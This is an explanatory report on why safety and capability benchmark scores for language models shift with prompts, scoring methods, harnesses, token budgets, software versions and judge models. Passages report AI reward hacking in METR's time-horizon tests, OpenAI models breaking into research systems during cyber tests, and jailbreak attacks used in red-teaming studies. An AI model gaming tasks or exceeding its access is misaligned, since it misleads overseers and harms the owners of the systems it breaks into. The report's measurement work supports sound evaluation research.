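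The last setting is whether to score the text that a model generates or the probabilities that it assigns to the possible answers. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model's most likely next word is "Zygote" at 40%, followed by A at 30%, B at 15%, C at 10% and D at 5%. If the harness compares only the four letters, the model gets the point because A is the most likely of them. If the harness scores the generated text, the model writes "Zygote" and gets no point. Comparing probabilities avoids formatting failures, but it also helps the model by ruling out every answer that isn't on the list, including the "Zygote" that a user would have seen.

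### The MMLU dispute

A public dispute in 2023 centred on how MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 areas of knowledge, was scored. Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to different implementations of the test. The original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, while HELM checked which letter the model wrote. The leaderboard used the lm-evaluation-harness package, which compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text.

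| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B under two implementations of MMLU but lost to it under the third, lm-evaluation-harness. That implementation did not lower every model's score, since GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher with it. The lm-evaluation-harness prompt also differed slightly, leaving out the line naming the subject and adding the word "Choices". Volunteers then rewrote its MMLU code to match the original implementation, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

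The dispute only partly applies to frontier models. Providers of closed models do not always reveal answer probabilities, so a leaderboard that includes those models usually has to score generated text. But testers then can't compare a closed model's score with an open model's older, probability-based score on the same benchmark.

### How often settings reverse a ranking

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) systematically varied the evaluation settings in *SafetyRepro* to see whether this changes which model scores better. They tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on just under 300 questions from each of five benchmarks.

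Li and colleagues found that scores varied widely with evaluation settings. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, for example, ranged from 0.140 to 0.693. They combined four prompt templates with zero, three or five worked examples and scored generated text at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, for 36 configurations. Scoring by answer probabilities added only 12 more, because temperature doesn't affect it. Four benchmarks used all 48 configurations, while CrowS-Pairs, which permits only probability scoring, used 12. This produced 204 results for each of the three models, or 612 in total.

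The rank-flip rate describes how often such variation changes the order of two models. If |C| is the number of configurations, N+ the number in which model A scores higher and N− the number in which model B does, then

rank-flip rate = min(N+, N−) / |C|.

A tie adds to |C| but not to either model's count of wins. The rate is 0 if one model never wins, and it cannot exceed 0.5. On TruthfulQA, the less common order of the least stable pair appeared in 23 of 48 configurations, a rate of 0.479. If a coin toss had decided each of the 48 comparisons, the expected rate for a single pair would be about 0.44.

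The table gives the rate for the least stable pair on each benchmark. It also shows how many of the six possible orders of the three models appeared in at least one configuration. The stricter settings exclude a temperature of 0.7 and a step-by-step reasoning template, because these have less precedent in published tests of this kind.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank-flip rate, all settings | Orders | Rank-flip rate, stricter settings | Orders |
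|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common falsehoods | 0.479 (23 of 48) | 5 | 0.407 (11 of 27) | 4 |
| BBQ | social bias | 0.438 (21 of 48) | 4 | 0.407 (11 of 27) | 3 |
| ToxiGen | implicit hate speech | 0.354 (17 of 48) | 5 | 0.444 (12 of 27) | 4 |
| XSTest | exaggerated refusal | 0.292 (14 of 48) | 6 | 0.333 (9 of 27) | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 0.250 (3 of 12) | 3 | 0.000 (0 of 9) | 2 |

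On XSTest, different configurations can produce all six possible rankings of the three models, so someone could have found a configuration to justify whichever ranking they wanted. The sixth ranking requires a temperature of 0.7.

Under the stricter settings, each benchmark produces one fewer distinct ranking of the models. The rank-flip rate falls on three benchmarks, most sharply on CrowS-Pairs, where no real reversals remain. CrowS-Pairs still shows two rankings because Li and colleagues break ties alphabetically. The rate rises on ToxiGen and XSTest, which can happen when most of the excluded configurations agreed with the majority. The more unusual settings therefore don't explain all of the instability.

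Much of the disagreement on TruthfulQA comes from the scoring method. Li and colleagues found that all 12 configurations that score answer probabilities ranked the models in the same order. Among those that score generated text, the reversal rate was 0.361. The pattern is clearest in the four simplest configurations, which use temperature 0 and no worked examples. Yi beat Mistral in the two that score generated text and lost to it in the two that score probabilities. In one of the generated-text configurations, Yi led by at least 15 points, which is too much to blame on the choice of questions. The two scoring methods behave like different tests. On ToxiGen and XSTest, by contrast, scoring generated text alone produces at least as many reversals as the full set of configurations.

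The XSTest result may be weak evidence about refusals. The software searched the models' answers for verdicts such as "safe" and "unsafe", which suggests that the models were classifying the prompts. In HELM and Inspect Evals, by contrast, a model replies to the prompt and a judge decides whether it refused. A model could recognize a prompt as harmless and still refuse to answer it.

Some configurations may also have broken the test. Every model's lowest score on both XSTest and ToxiGen is exactly 0.505, about what a model would get by giving the same verdict on every item in an evenly balanced set. The rank-flip rate ignores ties, so it would not count a reversal if both models in a pair failed this way, but it could if only one did.

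### How far the SafetyRepro results extend

The three models are small, and Li and colleagues compressed them to a 4-bit format so they would run on consumer hardware. The study includes no jailbreaks, long conversations or model judges, which are central to many safety leaderboards. The rank-flip rate also counts a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 15, so it is bound to be high for models of nearly equal quality. Qwen's and Mistral's average scores on ToxiGen, for example, are only 1.3 points apart.

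Compression does not seem to explain the results. Li and colleagues repeated 54 of the tests at 16-bit precision, and the median score changed by 1.7 points. The order of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. Some scores changed much more, including Yi's on XSTest, which fell by 20.7 points.

Model size may matter more. Li and colleagues ran the four simplest configurations on larger versions of two of the models, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B. On XSTest, the gap between a model's best and worst scores shrank from 34.6 points to 6.8 for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. The gap also shrank on ToxiGen, but it grew on TruthfulQA, from 49.4 points to 63.1 for Qwen and from 21.7 to 27.5 for Yi, and it grew slightly on BBQ for both. Larger models' scores may therefore vary less with format on some tests without being more stable in general. Two model families are too few to predict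 what would happen with a frontier model.

### One configuration in three packages

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B through three popular packages with nominally the same configuration: 300 questions, no worked examples, temperature 0 and the same random seed.

| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.460 | 0.617 | 0.677 | 21.7 points |
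| BBQ | not included | 0.910 | 0.683 | 22.7 points |

These spreads cannot be attributed to software versions alone, and Li and colleagues do not claim otherwise. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the benchmark's full answers, HELM ranks combined strings of question and answer, and Inspect shows the options and compares the probabilities of their letters. The packages also format the conversation differently. The questions may differ too, because each package draws its own 300 and the same seed may not select the same ones. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports this last problem in a re-run of one HELM benchmark, which followed the same recipe as the official run but selected different examples.

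Separating these causes would require rewriting the tests inside the packages. Whatever the cause, a leaderboard reader can't reproduce the score from "TruthfulQA, no worked examples, temperature 0" alone. Li and colleagues propose a disclosure form, the GRID card, that would record the package along with the settings.

Models can keep the same ranking even when their absolute scores differ. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own results with HELM's published scores for the 14 benchmarks and three models that both covered. The scores often differed considerably, but the order of the models was often the same. Most leaderboards run every model through the same package, which partly protects their rankings. Tables that combine scores from several sources don't have this protection.

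### Evidence from newer models

The best evidence on recent models comes from tests of cybersecurity knowledge. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions. It covered ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found 15 recurring faults in how the tests are built, run and scored.

The most dramatic case involved a stop sequence, a string of characters that tells the evaluation software to end the reply. One benchmark used a line break as its stop sequence. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut it off at the first line break and recorded an empty answer. Removing the stop sequence, allowing a longer reply and stripping out the reasoning together raised the score by 85.9 points. In a refusal test, the same fault could make a model look perfectly safe, because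 an empty reply contains nothing harmful.

Typical effects were much smaller than the largest ones. Changing the method of extracting answers affected eight of the ten models, by a median of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. Switching between scoring answer probabilities and scoring generated text also affected eight, by a median of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9. A frontier model's score is usually fairly stable, but a setting occasionally distorts it badly. Testers can catch many of these failures by counting empty and unreadable answers.

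Berriche and colleagues then ran all the benchmarks through one standardized harness. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Each model had eight chances to move that far, so the result is less serious than it sounds. These benchmarks also measure what a model knows about security, not whether it refuses to help an attacker.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six recent models on HarmBench, a refusal test, under 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models kept their places, but some of those in between changed order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell saw the same pattern with older models. Readers can probably trust a large gap between the top and bottom of a HarmBench table and treat neighbouring ranks in the middle as unsettled.

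### Changes between versions

Updates to a package can also change scores. Li and colleagues, for example, found eight faults in their own software and reran all 612 tests. The most serious fault cut off the end of prompts longer than 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The question was at the end, so the models sometimes had to answer without it. Prompts with five worked examples were affected most. The corrections changed average scores very little, but individual results moved by as much as 51 points.

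According to *Task Versioning*, Inspect Evals gives each test a version, such as 3-D, to warn users about changes. The number goes up when a change could make scores incomparable, for instance a new prompt, a dataset change or a bug fix that affects results. The letter changes when users need to run the test differently.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* shows how an update to a test can look like progress in the models. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, went from version 3-A to 4-B in one week in February 2026, and the new version raised the time limit to six minutes per sample. In the guide's illustrative figures, GPT-4o scores 0.909 on the old version and GPT-5 scores 0.955 on the new one. The longer time limit could explain some or all of the difference. The guide recommends running either the older model on the new version or the newer model on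 the old one.

Version numbers in Inspect Evals are a useful but imperfect guide to whether an update could change a score, so users also have to read the changelog. XSTest moved to 2-A on February 16, 2026 only because Inspect Evals had adopted a new numbering scheme. Four days earlier, under the old scheme, StrongREJECT had moved to 1.0.1 with a fix that changes which model acts as judge when the user doesn't name one. The StrongREJECT update was more likely to affect a score, even though its version number changed less.

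Test results also depend on the software that runs the tests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's changelog for Inspect, long Gemini responses "no longer stop at the per-request output cap". An update like this could change Google's scores but not other companies', even though no test had a new version number.

The software is also updated often. Inspect Evals released version 0.22.0 on September 25, 2026 and had reached 0.30.0 by November 23. Version 0.30.0 requires Inspect 0.3.285 or later, whereas Li and colleagues used Inspect 0.3.21, from August 2024, to compare packages. The spreads they reported may no longer describe the current software.

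Other packages have made similar changes. In 2024, MLCommons made Llama Guard 2 the default classifier for the safety test in ModelGauge, its testing package. In its *Releases*, MLCommons also warned that a change in formatting for the previous classifier "may affect results". HELM now changes less often because Stanford CRFM has put it in maintenance mode, with no fixed release schedule, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. That should make HELM's scores easier to compare over time, although the maintainers may take longer to fix faults.

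### Code that no longer runs

Reproducing a safety score requires working software. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 safety benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, all published between November 2022 and November 2024. Two researchers separately tried to run the example scripts from each available repository on a server with four A100 processors, with up to four hours for setup and debugging. Chu and colleagues kept the better result. The scripts ran without modification for only 39% of the repositories.

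The 39% figure for repositories that worked as published seems to be a share of all 31 benchmarks, although only 27 had a public repository. Twelve out of 31 rounds to 39%, and no whole number out of 27 does. If so, the other 61% includes the four benchmarks with no public code, as well as any that the researchers could not get to run, so it is not the share of repositories that need repairs. Of the 27 public repositories, 12, or 44%, would then have worked as published.

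That is still a poor record, and running an example script is much easier than reproducing a published score. A common cause of failure is code that uses another library without specifying a version. Version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library, for example, broke benchmark code written for the earlier version. Each research group then has to repair the code itself, and Chu and colleagues warn that different repairs may produce different results on the same benchmark.

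## Results for AI agents: tools, budgets and the software around the model

In a question-and-answer test, the harness sends the model a prompt and collects the reply. An agent test involves many steps, and a language model alone can only turn text into text, so the harness must also carry out the model's actions. It sends the model the task, performs the action the model requests, such as opening a web page, and returns the result so that the model can choose its next action. It repeats this loop until the run ends. The harness also controls when that happens and what information from earlier steps the model receives. Researchers often call this software a scaffold.

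*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight parts and illustrates them with an agent that researches a question on the web. Suppose the agent needs five sources and the third page fails to load. With a simple harness, the model gets an error message and has to decide whether to try again. Several long pages may fill its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and it may lose the sources it read first. The run ends when the model writes an answer, whether or not it is correct. A fuller harness reloads the page automatically, saves the model's notes and checks that the cited pages support the answer.

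The fuller harness could also change a safety result. In the example, the agent needs the user's approval to sign in to a site or submit a form. A test that counts unauthorised submissions might record none, even if the model tried to make several.

Comparisons show large differences, though they rarely isolate the harness. Gertler and colleagues cite one in which a model working as a single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to produce a broken computer game. The same model with the same prompt, in a harness that coordinated several agents, took 6 hours and $200 and produced a working one. The second run cost about 22 times as much, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the harness and how much from the extra spending. They also report that Claude Opus 4.5 completed one of 50 mobile-app tasks (2%) with one coding harness and six (12%) with another. A larger comparison kept the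 model and 169 coding tasks fixed and changed a package of harness settings, which raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

### Three kinds of claim

The right harness depends on what the test is supposed to establish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about the most a model can do, claims that one model does better than another, and claims that a model's safeguards hold. One test that uses a harness is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into.

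To find the most a model can do on the range, testers should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have, even if this means a different setup for each model. A failure in a poor harness is weak evidence of what the model could do in a good one.

To compare two models, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. They should also use one harness for both models, or a fixed set of harnesses that they choose in advance, so that neither model scores higher just because it had better software.

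A test of safeguards needs the safeguards switched on and an attacker with realistic resources. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5, its experts built a custom harness for the attack and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided. A test that used only simple prompts could have missed it. However, OpenAI warns that giving the attacker an unrealistically large budget would make the safeguards look worse than they are.

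Two models tested in the same harness are treated identically, but the harness can still understate what both can do. This can happen if it lacks compaction, which replaces the earlier steps of a long run with a summary so that the model can keep working once its context window is full. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction. A shared harness without it would understate GPT-5.5's ability, perhaps by more than it understates the other model's.

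Leaderboards mainly compare models, so a shared harness suits them. But readers may take the score as the limit of what a model can do. That mistake is more serious on a test of dangerous abilities, where it makes a model look safer than it is, than on a coding test, where it only makes a product look worse.

### Whether to use the developer's harness

OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline, which it calls a "common floor", in Codex, its own coding agent. It has a good reason to ask, since many users reach the models through Codex and a stripped-down interface can hide what the models can do. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the request, because Codex is its product and high capability scores help sell its models. But high scores are not always in its interest, since a high score on a dangerous ability can oblige it to add safeguards.

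OpenAI also suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. The case for this is weaker because, as Gertler and colleagues note, developers train models with particular harnesses, so Codex may suit OpenAI's models better than other developers' models.

CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows how much the software around a model can matter. SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public programming tasks, measures capability and is not part of the Risk Index. CAIS ran every model in Terminus-2, a simple harness that gives the model a command line and no special tools. It then reran the GPT-5.4 models in Codex to check its setup against OpenAI's published results.

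| Model | CAIS with Terminus-2 | CAIS with Codex | Developer's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | none given | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | none given | 51.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in the shared harness and loses by 4.3 points on the developers' own figures.

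CAIS found that GPT models consistently scored higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, by between 4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for the older GPT-5. The two Claude models scored about as well in Terminus-2 as Anthropic had reported, or slightly better, so the simple harness does not appear to have lowered their scores. The matching comparison would be with Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent of Codex, but CAIS gives no results for the Claude models there.

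CAIS's Codex results were still up to 3.7 points below OpenAI's. Chance could account for much of that gap, and so could settings such as CAIS's limit of 100 minutes per task. CAIS also blocked agents from cheating by looking up the fix in the project's version history or downloading the corrected code. A harness that allows either method may produce higher scores.

METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, found that neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 outperformed its own default harnesses (METR, 2026). It compared them on its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR chooses and adjusts a harness for each model on a small set of practice tasks before the real test. CAIS, by contrast, found a 25-point gain from Codex for GPT-5. The tasks differ, but the more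 likely explanation is that METR's harnesses are better than a bare command line. If so, an independent harness need not put a model at a disadvantage, as long as someone has worked on it.

### How much the budget changes

The elicitation budget is the tokens, attempts, time and money a test allows for drawing out a behaviour. OpenAI reports that when AISI raised the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the end. This result measures capability, and 59% is the largest gain AISI found. OpenAI does not say whether that gain is relative or in percentage points.

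Typical gains from a larger budget vary widely between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran three Anthropic and three OpenAI models on five capability benchmarks, running each task ten times. All the models used the same harness, with compaction and repeated attempts. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the usual one, or above the top of the range where published tests use a range of budgets.

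| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Raised to | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

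Budgets may still matter on the two software benchmarks despite the small gains there, because the usual budgets were already large and the researchers less than doubled them. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is a clearer case of extra tokens not helping, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

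Results also depend on the number of attempts allowed. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted a run as a success if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the success rate by 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and by 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct. Such feedback is realistic for someone trying to break into a computer, who can see whether the attempt worked, but not for most exams.

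AISI's cyber results show how the token budget can affect safety decisions. From its tests on short hacking tasks, AISI estimated the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a company had promised stronger protections for any model that could do a full working day of expert hacking, the same model would fall well short of that threshold on the smaller budget and pass it on the larger one.

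A small token budget also understates the gap between newer and older models, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models from the past year, the growth trend in AISI's time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A low limit affects results most on the longest tasks, which need the most tokens. On "The Last Ones", a cyber range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

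Testers can't simply remove the limit, because long runs are expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one academic leaderboard's 21,730 agent runs at about $40,000. It also cites a study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on the agent's configuration. AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several budgets. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as the model starts to succeed, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that would fail anyway.

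Another way to save money is to repeat tests fewer times. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating tasks once the estimate is precise enough. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without changing the scores. Those benchmarks included mathematics and writing tests, so the savings on long agent tasks may differ. Because the tool reduces the number of runs but not each run's token budget, it is safer than cutting every run short.

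### Successes that come from cheating

A larger budget gives a model more chances to solve a task, but also to find a shortcut. According to OpenAI, METR's initial tests of GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, or getting credit through a loophole in the task or its scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

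The estimate can move this far because it depends on a small number of long tasks. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long each task takes a human, and its estimate is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, so changing the results on a handful of them can shift the upper end of the curve considerably.

A newer model shows the problem at its worst. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness, a simple loop of actions and results. It reported three estimates:

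- about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours;
- about 71 hours if the tests with cheating are discarded, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

All three treatments have drawbacks. Counting cheating runs as failures can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them removes several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three numbers robust. METR also warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

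Time horizons measure capability, but they also inform judgments about safety thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for models that can improve AI systems themselves. METR relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach this level. The conclusion may well be right, but another team could not derive it from METR's test. METR also believes the wording of its prompts and task instructions can influence how much a model cheats, so this too may depend on the harness.

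### When the harness changes a safety score

The results so far concern what agents can do, and there is less evidence on how harnesses affect their safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models with questions on social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and inside three harnesses, for a total of 60,112 scored answers.

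Two of the harnesses, ReAct and one that used several agents, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one additional unsafe answer in 14. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering an open-ended question. Gringras found that changing the format alone could move scores by about 5 to 20 points, which suggests that much of the 7.3-point fall came from the change in format rather than from the model becoming less safe.

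The average also combines opposite effects. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so no single correction would convert direct scores into map-reduce scores. However, these were written questions, and a model's answer about bias is weak evidence of whether it would delete someone's files.

OpenAI has reported a much larger effect on how agents behave. In July 2026, its models broke into some of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during such tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt.

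OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the experiments preliminary and describes the baseline as the lighter, more generic system prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. It also names the Codex harness, while the other account names ChatGPT. An outside team would need to know which is correct before re-running the experiments.

The finding is plausible, since Codex's system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is unclear which change caused the difference. OpenAI also does not report the two underlying rates or the number of runs, so an outside team can't work out how many runs it would need to check the result. Gertler and colleagues rightly caution that the result applies to one evaluation and is not a general safety multiplier.

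Even a much smaller effect would matter for a leaderboard of agent behavior. Testing in a bare research harness could greatly exaggerate the risk from ChatGPT or Codex, while testing in the production harness could understate the risk from agents that other companies build on the same model with their own prompts and controls.

### METR's change of harness

Leaderboard operators sometimes have to replace their software. In January 2026, METR openly switched from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to AISI's Inspect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives results for five models on the old task set in both programs.

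| Model | Time horizon in Vivaria, minutes | Time horizon in Inspect, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The models ranked in the same order in Vivaria and Inspect. When METR compared scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference, and both did better in Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34% rise may be due to chance, because the interval for its Inspect estimate runs from 71 to 437 minutes. METR suspects that GPT-4o and o3 were somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts, but it does not know why they did better in Vivaria.

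METR also expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks at the same time, so it ran three models on the new tasks in both packages. The results were very close. For example, the time horizon of o3 was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 minutes in Inspect.

These extra runs separate the effects of the two changes for some models. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate fell from 289 minutes to 270 when only the software changed, and rose to 320 when the tasks changed too. The new tasks had the larger effect, though both shifts are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. GPT-5's estimate rose much more, from 138 minutes to 214, but METR did not run GPT-5 on the same tasks with both the old and new software. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. This is reasonable given the results for other models, but the published comparison is not enough to check it for GPT-5.

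The revision also made progress look faster, shortening the estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR published both versions, so readers can see that part of the apparent acceleration came from the revision.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. The others were too old or too weak to affect the trend, would have needed extensive changes to the harness, or were no longer publicly available. The estimates for two of the 14, o1-preview and an early GPT-4, come from running the new tasks in the old software, because METR ran these models before their provider retired them.

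## Graders, repeated runs and sampling error

After a harness collects a model's answers, a grader decides which are harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its failures. Of these, 39 used trained classifiers, 35 used language models as judges, 14 searched the answers for refusal phrases and 13 used human graders. Many combined several methods.

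These graders look for different things. Suppose a model is asked for fake news and writes an obviously silly headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it is false. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the model did not refuse. A classifier's verdict may depend on whether its list of harms includes misinformation. A person might decide that the headline couldn't hurt anyone. The written criteria for such decisions are called a rubric. Only five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

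Some judges give a score, so testers also need a threshold for counting an answer as harmful. One judge in the study by Wan and colleagues scored answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The threshold made little difference for a judge that scored from 0 to 10, because nearly all its scores were near 0 or 10.

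A model can rank situations correctly by risk and still mislabel them if the threshold is poorly chosen. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) asked small models to label photographed situations as safe or unsafe. Qwen3.5-2B assigned an 8.5% probability of being unsafe to a view from above a rail yard and 26.9% to a view from the track. It labelled both safe because the label changes only at 50%.

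Testers can also let several judges vote. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) used seven judges and counted an answer as harmful if more than half of those that returned a verdict labeled it harmful. This took four votes when all seven returned a verdict and three when two of them failed to.

### How much judges disagree

Wan and colleagues gave eight graders the same 1,040 answers, which two older Llama models had produced under the GCG suffix attack. One researcher also labelled every answer by hand and found 48 (4.6%) harmful. All eight graders called 918 answers harmless and 10 harmful. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled harmful. The table shows four graders' errors, measured against the hand labels.

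| Grader | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | Harmless answers flagged (of 992) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's rate of harmful answers is only one percentage point from the hand-labelled rate, but 45 of the 58 answers it flagged were harmless. The rates are close because its false alarms offset the harmful answers it missed. A plausible overall rate is therefore weak evidence that a grader labels individual answers correctly.

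The choice of grader also changed which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama-2 an attack success rate of 4.4% and Llama-3 1.9%. OpenAI Moderation gave them 3.5% and 7.7%. Hand labeling gave 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's fake news stories and reviews, while OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, because it was given only the answer, not the request. One person assigned the hand labels, and someone else might have defined a successful attack differently, but counting a refusal as one is an error under any definition.

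*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a similar reversal between two Claude models. With a rule-based judge, a jailbreak's success rate is 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet; with a ChatGPT judge, the rates are 64% and 36%.

The study by Jeon and colleagues is much larger, with 563,216 answers from 16 models. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa for the seven judges was 0.23. It was lowest, at 0.095, for attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Discarding every answer that received between one and four harmful votes raised kappa to about 0.8 but removed 45% of the data. Kappa was bound to rise, because the judges had disagreed on every discarded answer.

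*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 answers to HarmBench attacks. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. However, the sample contained only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. It left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges' accuracy on a whole benchmark would be higher.

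An attack success rate counts the answers that judges flag as harmful. By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% were false alarms. The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but its statement that the least harmful rating was the most common supports the counts. Having the judges vote would not reliably fix this, because on some requests they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong.

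### When the judge changes

A live leaderboard eventually has to replace its judge, and the new judge may score the same answers differently. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety testing, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as judges of the same 190 conversation turns, using identical instructions at temperature 0. The tested models' measured rate of compliance with harmful requests was 12.1% with GPT-4o as judge and 4.7% with GPT-5.2. If a leaderboard made this switch between two updates, a model added afterwards could show less than half the compliance rate of an identical model added before.

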